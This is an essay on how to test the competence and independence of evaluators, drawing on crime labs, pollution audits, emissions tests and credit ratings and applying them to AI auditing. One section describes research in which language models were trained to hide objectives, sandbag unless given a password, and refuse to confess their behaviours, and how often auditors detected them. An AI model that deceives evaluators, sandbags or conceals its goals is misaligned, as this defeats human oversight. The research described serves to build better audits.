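ISO/IEC 17025 is the most demanding of the established credentials, and the crime laboratory of Washington, D.C. had it. A certificate from ANAB (2020), an American accreditation body, included firearms in the laboratory's scope. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021) for January 2021 record that ANAB had also reviewed the firearms unit, including staff competence, at the laboratory's request. Less than three months after that meeting, ANAB suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation.

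*Statement of Karl A. Racine, Attorney General for the District of Columbia* (2021), given to the city council, describes a dispute over cartridge cases from two murder scenes. Four of the laboratory's examiners decided that they came from the same gun, but examiners hired by federal prosecutors disagreed. Prosecutors commissioned an audit, and the laboratory would not let the auditors in. The three auditors used what they could get and found five more cases in which outside examiners had contradicted the laboratory and appeared to be right. A judge then ordered the laboratory to hand over documents, which showed that its managers had quietly ordered more tests in the murder case. In one set of tests, two of the laboratory's own examiners had agreed with the outside examiners, but the managers did not disclose the result.

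Racine's office was in a dispute with the laboratory, whose leaders complained that prosecutors were trying to influence its results. But the accreditor found the auditors' evidence credible. ANAB (2021) wrote in its suspension letter that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team". WTOP's *Another unit of DC's long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025) reports that the forensic biology and chemistry units did not regain accreditation until late 2023, and the fingerprint unit did not until January 2025.

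During the dispute, the laboratory's leaders kept pointing to their accreditation as proof that nothing was wrong. Racine told the council that the accreditation process is not designed to uncover that kind of misconduct. Assessors look mainly at what a laboratory shows them. The errors were discovered because someone else examined the same cartridge cases.

### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center is accredited by the same body, to the same standard, but decided that this was not enough. Accreditation requires proficiency tests, but analysts in American crime laboratories knew when they were taking one, as the center (2016) pointed out in a press release, so they had reason to take extra care. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary cases than on samples they knew to be tests.

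Houston therefore began slipping fake cases into its analysts' ordinary work in September 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff from a separate quality division buy blood with a known alcohol level, or handle a crowbar and record whose fingers touched it. They invent a suspect, an address and an offence, pack the item the way the police would, and send it through the police property room. Several police officers have agreed to let the division file requests in their names. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for fake cases to equal about 5% of its normal workload.

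It is hard to make the fake cases look ordinary enough to pass as real ones. Analysts spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and others noticed fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. The laboratory gives a Starbucks card to anyone who correctly identifies a fake and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. Running the programme takes at least two full-time staff. The blood samples cost $28,901 in 2018, while the supplies for most other sections cost almost nothing.

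By the end of 2018, the quality division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had finished 901. They recognised 51 as fakes. The laboratory rated all 901 satisfactory.

The laboratory marked its own work, so that record depends partly on what it counted as an error. In one case an analyst copied only some of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and went ahead with a drug test that made it impossible. The laboratory changed its procedures each time, as the programme intends, but an outsider might well have counted both as errors. Although they give good reasons, Hundl and colleagues also attribute every unexpected result to the way the quality staff had prepared the sample.

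The firearms results show how much the marking can matter. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 fake cases up to June 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they called 119 of the 386 true matches "inconclusive", and 106 of the 143 true non-matches. At that rate, a defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet would have had about one chance in four of hearing so from the laboratory. All the inconclusive answers counted as satisfactory. The laboratory had made some comparisons hard on purpose, and "inconclusive" is often the right answer for a damaged bullet, but an examiner who gave that answer every time could have had a perfect record.

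In the same data, Neuman and colleagues found that neither experience nor training programme made a significant difference to how often examiners reached a definite answer. The eleven examiners had between 5.5 and 23 years' experience, and about half had trained at the Houston police laboratory. Eleven people are too few to settle whether credentials matter, but the finding does not support choosing an evaluator by years of experience.

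### How much a clean record proves

If an evaluator's true error rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule in the previous section comes from this result. An evaluator with 30 clean tests could still be wrong up to 10% of the time.

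In Houston, the analysts saw through 51 of the 901 cases, and in another 40 the firearms examiners knew that a colleague's conclusions were being kept from them as a check. That leaves 810 cases, which would put the error rate below about 0.4% if the laboratory's marking is right. But most of these were blood-alcohol and drug tests, and skill at those tells a court nothing about skill at DNA. The DNA section had completed only 16 blind cases, so its true error rate could have been as high as 17%. The audio and video section had completed four, which allows an error rate of 53%. (With so few tests the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough, and these two figures come from the full formula.)

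The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. Houston's DNA samples each came from one person, so even 1,000 correct results would not show that the section can interpret a mixture. The rule doesn't apply to tests like the 900 run on KPMG's agent, because testers deliberately choose nasty attacks rather than sampling at random from a day's use.

### Auditors who looked for planted faults

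AI researchers have run something close to a blind proficiency test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the reward model, a separate program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to keep quiet about doing so. Four teams who did not know this investigated the model, and three of them found the objective.

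That was an impressive result for the methods, but it is a poor measure of auditors' competence. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four attempts were on the same model, so there is no way to tell from them how the teams would do with a different fault. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the others could inspect its internals and training data, so its failure may have had more to do with access than with skill.

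Auditors have done worse in larger tests since then. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, describes a harder game. "Sandbagging" means that a model hides its ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, which the team had added to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

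The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models. In a second round, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they got two right. Calling all five models honest would have gotten three right. The auditors did make some progress, because training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full ability every time, but the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

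Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate a detection rate from one team and so few models. The game may also have been harder than finding accidental faults, because the people who prepared the models were trying to beat the auditors. It was still a fair test of auditing a developer that has something to hide.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got much bigger numbers by using an AI auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country, and taught the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it named the right behaviour in 35.5% of its 896 attempts. With the best tool, which had another AI model write many different openings for the target to complete,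 it reached 58.0%. Better models have come out since and would probably score higher.

Even these figures rest on lenient scoring, because the auditor could list ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model also had something to find, so AuditBench does not measure false alarms. But it does show how much an auditor's score depends on who builds the test. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also had the tougher training against confessing. Having the right tools is also not enough to make an evaluator competent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up good clues on their own but did not help the agent, which ignored them or could not tell the clues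 from noise.

### Building a proficiency test for AI evaluators

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* summarises the conditions that PCAST, the White House's scientific advisers, set out in 2016 for a sound test of forensic examiners. There should be enough examiners and samples to give a useful estimate. The samples should match the quality of those in real cases. Nobody the examiner talks to should know the answer, and the people running the test should have no stake in the outcome. All four conditions carry over to AI fairly easily. The Houston programme met at most three of them.

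The test cases would be models with known faults, mixed with sound models, some of which should have harmless quirks, as in the British game, because real models have many. The builders should plant the faults by several methods, since AuditBench shows that one method can make every auditor look highly skilled. For an auditor of controls, the cases would be company records with a planted failure, such as a release that a manager approved before the safety tests had finished.

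Testing an evaluator is expensive mainly because it takes many cases. To be 95% sure that an evaluator catches at least nine faults in ten, a buyer would need to see it find the fault in about 30 faulty models in a row. Allowing one miss raises the number to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. Measuring false alarms just as precisely takes another 30 sound models. The first round of the British game took 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, a test with 60 models would take 1,920 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Hardly any evaluator could afford that, though several could share the cost of building the models. An AI auditor could take the test far more cheaply, but its score would apply to a human firm only if the firm actually leaves the work to the AI auditor.

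The test is blind only if its cases arrive as ordinary work. Arranging this required help from the police in Houston, and would require help from a developer here. Once an evaluator had agreed in general to surprise tests, the developer might send it a doctored version of the developer's next model for a routine pre-release check. An ordinary open-weight model with a planted fault probably wouldn't work, because an evaluator expecting a new frontier model would recognise it as quickly as the Houston examiner recognised the gun.

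A quicker method is to test parts of the job. Testers could take a few transcripts in which a model cheats, record how it cheats, and add them to the thousands that an evaluator reviews. They could also slip an altered log into the records that an auditor samples. Each test would take hours to prepare rather than weeks, so an evaluator could build up a few hundred results in a year or two. The tests would show whether the evaluator notices clues, which the D.C. laboratory's firearms examiners apparently did not always do, but not whether it can put them together.

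Two evaluators can also examine the same system without a known answer to check them against. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is easy to do, and disagreement is a useful warning. But agreement can't replace a known answer, because evaluators can agree and still be wrong, as four examiners in Washington were about the cartridge cases.

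### How evaluators could game it

An evaluator that realises it is being tested can put its best people on the test. It can also hire a famous specialist for the test and send somebody cheaper to the real job, a particular risk with subcontractors. The test results should therefore list the people who did the work, and a buyer should ask for the same people on its own job.

Hedging is probably the easiest way for an evaluator to game the test, and it can look like scientific caution. An evaluator that writes "we found no conclusive evidence of hidden behaviour" about every model will never be plainly wrong, and one that lists ten possible problems with every model will usually have mentioned the real one. The scoring has to penalise both, so it should count missed faults, false alarms and non-answers separately. The British game is a good example to copy. Its auditors had to state how confident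 they were that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident about the real sandbaggers and no more than 50% confident about the honest models, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough.

Evaluators can also study for the test. The 56 AuditBench models are public so that researchers can improve their tools on them, and an evaluator that has practised on all of them will do well without being any better at evaluating a new one. A serious test needs secret models, which its builders replace as people figure out how they behave.

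The people who run a test have incentives as well. Neuman and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised commercial proficiency tests for being too easy. A company that sells tests to laboratories has little reason to fail its customers. The test's builders should write down the correct answers and the passing standard before testing starts, so that nobody can later blame an awkward result on a badly prepared sample. They should also publish how many times each evaluator took the test, because one that fails four times and passes on the fifth may just have been lucky.

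## How payment and selection change what experts find

A skilled evaluator can still leave a serious fault out of its report, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts on it. Clients can cause this without asking for it. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client, and some evaluators come to favour the client without noticing. Clients can also shop around for a lenient evaluator, which can skew findings without any evaluator changing its behaviour, because strict evaluators get less work. A client that controls the scope can ask an honest evaluator a question that is likely to have a favourable answer.

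Researchers have studied these mechanisms in courts, factories, garages, bond markets and drug trials. Two of the main studies are experiments, which are good at separating cause from coincidence. The others compare existing records, which makes other explanations harder to rule out.

### Experts who did not notice their own bias

Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to reach opinions that favour the side that hired them. It is hard to study in real trials because a prosecutor may have picked an expert who was already harsh. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues got around this by deceiving their participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day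 workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders, in exchange for some paid consulting. Of these, 108 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to be told that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

All the experts received the same four real case files and scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect dramatic and says it was much larger on the more subjective instrument. That makes sense, because a scorer using more judgment has more chances to favour one side.

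These are differences between group averages, so a few experts may have been heavily biased and others not at all. The gap could be wider in real trials, because lawyers choose experts whose views they already know, or narrower, because experts have to defend their scores under cross-examination. The experiment covers only one kind of assessment, though Murrie told Medical Xpress in *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that the results resembled recent evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis.

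Money probably played a small part. Big Think presents the experiment as evidence that bias can arise even when money is not explicitly involved. But the experts were paid as consultants, and some may have hoped for more work, so the experiment doesn't completely separate that motive from allegiance.

Murrie thinks most people in the field try to be objective. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun," he told Pacific Standard for *Bias in the Court*. If he is right, asking evaluators whether a client has influenced them is not much use, because honest evaluators will say no and may be wrong. A signed declaration of objectivity has the same weakness. In litigation, a lawyer can sometimes hide from the expert which side is paying, but an AI evaluator nearly always knows whose model it is testing.

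### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor since 1996. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution board. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false readings.

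Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. The readings were also suspicious. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent technicians repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in the band.

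Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to try a different system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings. In a back-check, someone else repeats part of an evaluator's work to see whether the first report was true. The staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year the fund also began to pay for accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

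Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some false reporting continued: auditors still put 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining.

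The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

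The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus and the back-checks may both have mattered. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. At plants in the old system, auditors became more accurate after technicians back-checked one of the auditors' clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

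Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep inventing readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants would still look for lenient auditors. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

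### What the state did next

3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, records that the pollution board approved a similar system in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, with random assignment, a fee set in advance, and rechecks by academic experts. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the board's software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither officials nor auditors decide who audits which plant. Its account gives no accuracy figures for the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

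Plants in Gujarat still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. Much of the conflict of interest seems to come from letting the auditee choose, so payment by the auditee does not necessarily corrupt an evaluation if someone else appoints the evaluator and sets the fee.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors who have family or financial ties to the project. However, they also allow auditors to carry out audits that the project's proponent assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. It is hard to see how a company could assign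 its own audit and also receive a randomly assigned auditor, so a lot depends on the guidelines.

### Garages that compete by passing cars

New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test but lets drivers choose which private station does it. The price is about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations can't undercut each other, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

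Drivers whose car failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also repair cars. One estimate put service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep at more than $2,200 a year, so losing a customer costs a station far more than the price of a test.

After controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the station's area, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars fail, so this means that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 such passes over the four years.

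Stations decide where to open, so this was not an experiment, and Bennett and colleagues say they can't definitively call the relationship causal. But the details fit leniency better than most other explanations. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more stations nearby. The effect appeared on cars built before 2001, where mechanics can more easily fake a pass by erasing stored fault codes, and almost disappeared on newer cars. New stations responded to competition most strongly, and they also needed customers most, since about three quarters of them stopped testing within two years.

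Government checks did not solve the problem. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once, sometimes undercover, and suspended or revoked 175 licences. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found something similar when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

Strict testing stations lose trade because drivers go back to the places that passed them. This happens even if drivers bribe no one and don't know that a station is lenient. A regulator who saw many firms competing to do the tests at a low fixed price might think the market was healthy.

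### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). Between those years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

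Jiang and colleagues (2012) used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. When S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, its ratings should have risen more evenly.

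The study covers one switch by one agency half a century ago, and it doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had used an agency for longer received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. This suggests that they did not deserve the better ratings, and that repeat business contributed to them. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of companies rated by both an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

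Investors who pay for ratings can also bias them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial regulations let some investors hold less capital against a bond with a better rating, so an investor who wants a risky, high-yield bond may also want it to have a good rating. Fazeli's paper is a draft about one agency, but the reasoning applies more widely. A hospital that has already bought an X-ray program might want a favorable report on it as much as the company that made it does.

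### Whether reputation keeps paid auditors honest

Defenders of paid auditors argue that reputation restrains them. A rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so an agency that rates its clients too generously should eventually lose business. Some evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues report signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also think reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, which have more to lose. Mählmann found that investors paid less for the bonds of companies that had long relationships with their rating agencies, so some investors do notice generous ratings and discount them.

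The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the current system, concluding that payment by issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008–09 financial crisis, the higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the order of the ratings but doesn't settle whether they were too high. If an agency rated every bond two grades too high, the better bonds would still default less often than the worse ones, but investors would take on more risk than they realised.

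Reputation evidently did not prevent the false readings in Gujarat or the lenient tests in New York. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulation. Adding competitors can make reports less reliable. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found ratings rose when a third agency began to compete with the two large rating agencies.

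A bad report damages an evaluator's reputation only if someone discovers it was bad. Investors find out when a bond defaults, perhaps years later. The neighbours of a factory in Gujarat had no practical way to find out that an auditor had invented a reading.

### Who chooses the question in a drug trial

A company that pays for research can also influence the answer by deciding what the researchers study. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

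The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). That estimate comes from only six papers, but it is a good reason to read an evaluator's results before its summary.

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias with the standard checks on a study's methods. A trial can pass those checks and still compare a new drug with a weak rival, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or stay unpublished if it fails. The developers of DNA software made similar choices when they decided which samples to test. Companies may also pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the difference.

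The review gives better evidence of how often sponsored studies are favourable than of how much they exaggerate. Nineteen of the papers looked at effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently to be combined, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

### The price of an adverse report

An evaluator might soften a report to protect future fees, but the risk of being caught could deter it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an evaluator expects $3 million in future fees from a developer and has just found a serious fault. Reporting the fault plainly would cut the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $900,000. Softening the report would carry a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in penalties and other business, an expected loss of $250,000.

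Expected cost of reporting plainly = 0.30 × $3 million = $0.9 million

Expected cost of softening = 0.05 × $5 million = $0.25 million

Reporting honestly costs the evaluator $0.65 million more than softening its findings. A reputation for honesty would have to bring in at least that much business from other clients to make up the difference.

Now suppose someone rechecks a random 20% of reports and recognises every softened one among them. The expected cost of softening rises to 0.20 × $5 million, or $1 million, which is slightly more than the $0.9 million cost of honesty. The two costs are equal at a detection rate of 18% (0.18 × $5 million = $0.9 million).

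The margin is thin, and it depends on how good the back-checks are. If they miss half of the softened reports, they catch only 10%, and softening costs $0.5 million. The size of the penalty matters just as much. A small firm with only $2 million to lose can't really pay $5 million, so a perfect 20% back-check would cost it only $0.4 million on average. In both cases softening pays again. (Adding the original 5% chance of discovery would raise these figures a little but would not change any of the answers.)

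Random assignment instead keeps an adverse report from reducing the evaluator's future fees, because the developer can't decide whether the evaluator gets more work. Even a 5% chance that a false report is discovered then makes honesty more profitable, unless the developer offers a bribe. Gujarat used both methods, a sensible precaution when nobody knows the true figures.

The calculation applies to an evaluator that knows it is softening a report and weighs the consequences. Most of the experts in Murrie's study probably did neither. A penalty can't directly deter a bias that people don't know they have, but back-checks can at least show an evaluator that its readings repeatedly favour the client.

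### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators face the same basic incentives. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies hires its own auditor, and nothing in the accord stops a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Very few companies work at the frontier, so an evaluator that upsets one may lose a large share of its possible income. The New York results suggest that a new evaluation firm looking for its first clients is under the most pressure to be lenient, though AI evaluators differ from garages in many ways and the pressure may be weaker.

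Unconscious allegiance may be a bigger problem for AI than for pollution, because so much of evaluating AI depends on judgment. For example, if a model fails its first few attempts at a dangerous task, an evaluator who likes the developer's staff might stop there and sincerely believe they had tested enough. The developer may also decide which version of the model the evaluator tests, with which tools and for how long.

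Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. They worked in Gujarat because pollution has a true value that a second person can measure at the same pipe with the same equipment. Some AI results can be checked the same way. A second laboratory can rerun an X-ray program on the same images, repeat a benchmark on the same model, or check the same safety logs against the auditor's description. This works only if the developer keeps the exact version that the first evaluator tested and lets the second laboratory use it.

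A second evaluator cannot check many of the most important AI risks by repeating a measurement. Nobody can measure whether a model would deceive its users in a situation that has never come up, or whether the remaining danger is small enough to justify a release. If the two evaluators disagree, it may be impossible to tell whether the first softened its report or made a reasonable judgment. Imposing a large penalty on that basis would be unfair, and an evaluator that knows this has less to fear from a back-check.

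Evaluators could reduce the problem by separating what they observed from what they concluded. Other people can test an observation such as "The model disabled its monitor in 3 of 200 runs." They can't test a conclusion such as "The model is unlikely to resist oversight" in the same way, but they can ask which observations support it. Planting faults for evaluators to find would also give some judgments a known answer. Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters more for the remaining judgments, because random assignment removes the reward for leniency even when nobody can check the answer. AI evaluators would probably need assignments of several years, since they take time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

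Accurate reports also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the pollution board could cut off their electricity, while plants only slightly over the limit faced little risk of penalties and changed little. The White House accord has no such penalties behind it, so for now each company's directors mostly decide whether a truthful audit changes anything.

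## Screening an evaluator for conflicts of interest

The six companies in the White House accord will each choose their own auditor, whereas Gujarat assigns auditors at random. Screening is the next best protection after random assignment. It can rule out people who would lose money or friends by reporting a fault, and reveal the remaining ties to readers, but it can't remove an auditor's wish to be hired again.

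### Listing the ties

The screener first has to decide whose ties count. On the evaluator's side, this means the firm, its owners, everyone who works on the job (including subcontractors), and their partners and close relatives. On the other side, it means the developer, its parent company and its competitors. Readers should also know if an auditor owns shares in a competitor, because that gives the auditor a reason to be harsh.

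Each person then lists every tie, with its dates and value. UKRI, Britain's main research funder, tells its assessors in its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists* to recognise an interest, disclose it, and then eliminate or manage it. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers disclose their interests and the university decides which ones are a problem. AI evaluators could copy MIT's approach, because a person with a tie is badly placed to judge how much it matters. Both documents also state that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, which may make people more willing to disclose their ties honestly.

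A reasonable default for each kind of tie would be:

| Tie | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | Bar for the firm and the lead auditor; disclose for specialists | A bad report could cost the holder money |
| Past employment there | Bar from leading the audit for at least a year; disclose after that | The person may be judging friends or their own work |
| Expected employment there | Bar job talks until the report is out | The developer could reward a kind report |
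| Consulting and other services | Bar related work for a year before and after | The other work may be worth more than the audit |
| A large share of revenue | Limit, and disclose the percentage | Losing the client could sink the firm |
| Donations | Bar gifts from the developer and its staff; disclose other large donors | A gift can stop at any time |
| Free computing | Limit to what the evaluation needs; disclose the value | It can replace money the evaluator would otherwise have to raise |
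| Personal relationships | Bar partners and close family; disclose friendships | Nobody wants to damage a spouse's career |
| Having helped design what is now under examination | Bar | The evaluator would have to criticise its own work |

The size of a financial tie matters as much as its kind. Suppose an evaluator who used to work for the developer still owns $2 million of its shares, and a damning report would lower the share price by 5%. Writing that report would cost her $100,000, possibly more than her fee. Her colleague has $500,000 in an index fund that holds 1% of its assets in the developer, so his stake is $5,000 and the same report would cost him $250. She should not lead the audit, but he only needs to disclose the fund. Open Philanthropy, a funder, makes a similar distinction in its rules on personal investments by staff, which exempt index funds but forbid trading in companies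 on a restricted list.

Free computing is harder to judge. Letting an auditor use the product under audit is hardly a bribe, and charging for it would only make thorough testing more expensive. But the evaluator may come to depend on that free computing for its other research. A non-profit that receives $3 million worth of free computing from one developer and $9 million in donations from outside the AI industry can truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies, even though that developer provides a quarter of its resources.

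### Five sets of rules

Legislators have been writing conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators for decades. The best known is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs the financial auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress passed it in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the company in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other work. Newer rules cover online platforms, hiring software and AI systems.

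| Rule | Other work | Time limits | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Bans eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping and designing financial systems; the board's audit committee must approve most others | Lead and reviewing partners step down after five years; the firm can stay | The firm must register with the audit regulator, the PCAOB |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (EU) | Bans services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit | Ten consecutive years for the firm | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence |
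| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Bars anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool | None | None |
| General-purpose AI code of practice (EU) | No specific ban | None | Expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, good information security |
| AI Act, notified bodies (EU) | Bans consultancy that could compromise the body's judgment, and any part in designing or marketing high-risk AI | None | A national authority checks the body before it can start work |

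Sarbanes-Oxley also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The rule targets auditors who go easy on a client in the hope of a job there. The same thing could easily happen in AI, where developers often pay far more than evaluators can.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to commission independent audits every year. The auditor can't also provide the platform with non-audit services related to the matters under audit. Because the audits are annual, a firm that keeps the audit has to give up that related work for as long as it does so. A large accounting firm could still do the platform's tax work, although some guides suggest a broader ban. Tremau's *The DSA audits*, for example, describes a ban on "non-audit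 services" without mentioning that limit. As the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows, an auditor also can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and must have proven objectivity and professional ethics.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is easy to obey but does less than it seems to, because an auditor can still hope for future fees. Brundage and colleagues add that AI auditors may worry about losing access to the developer's models.

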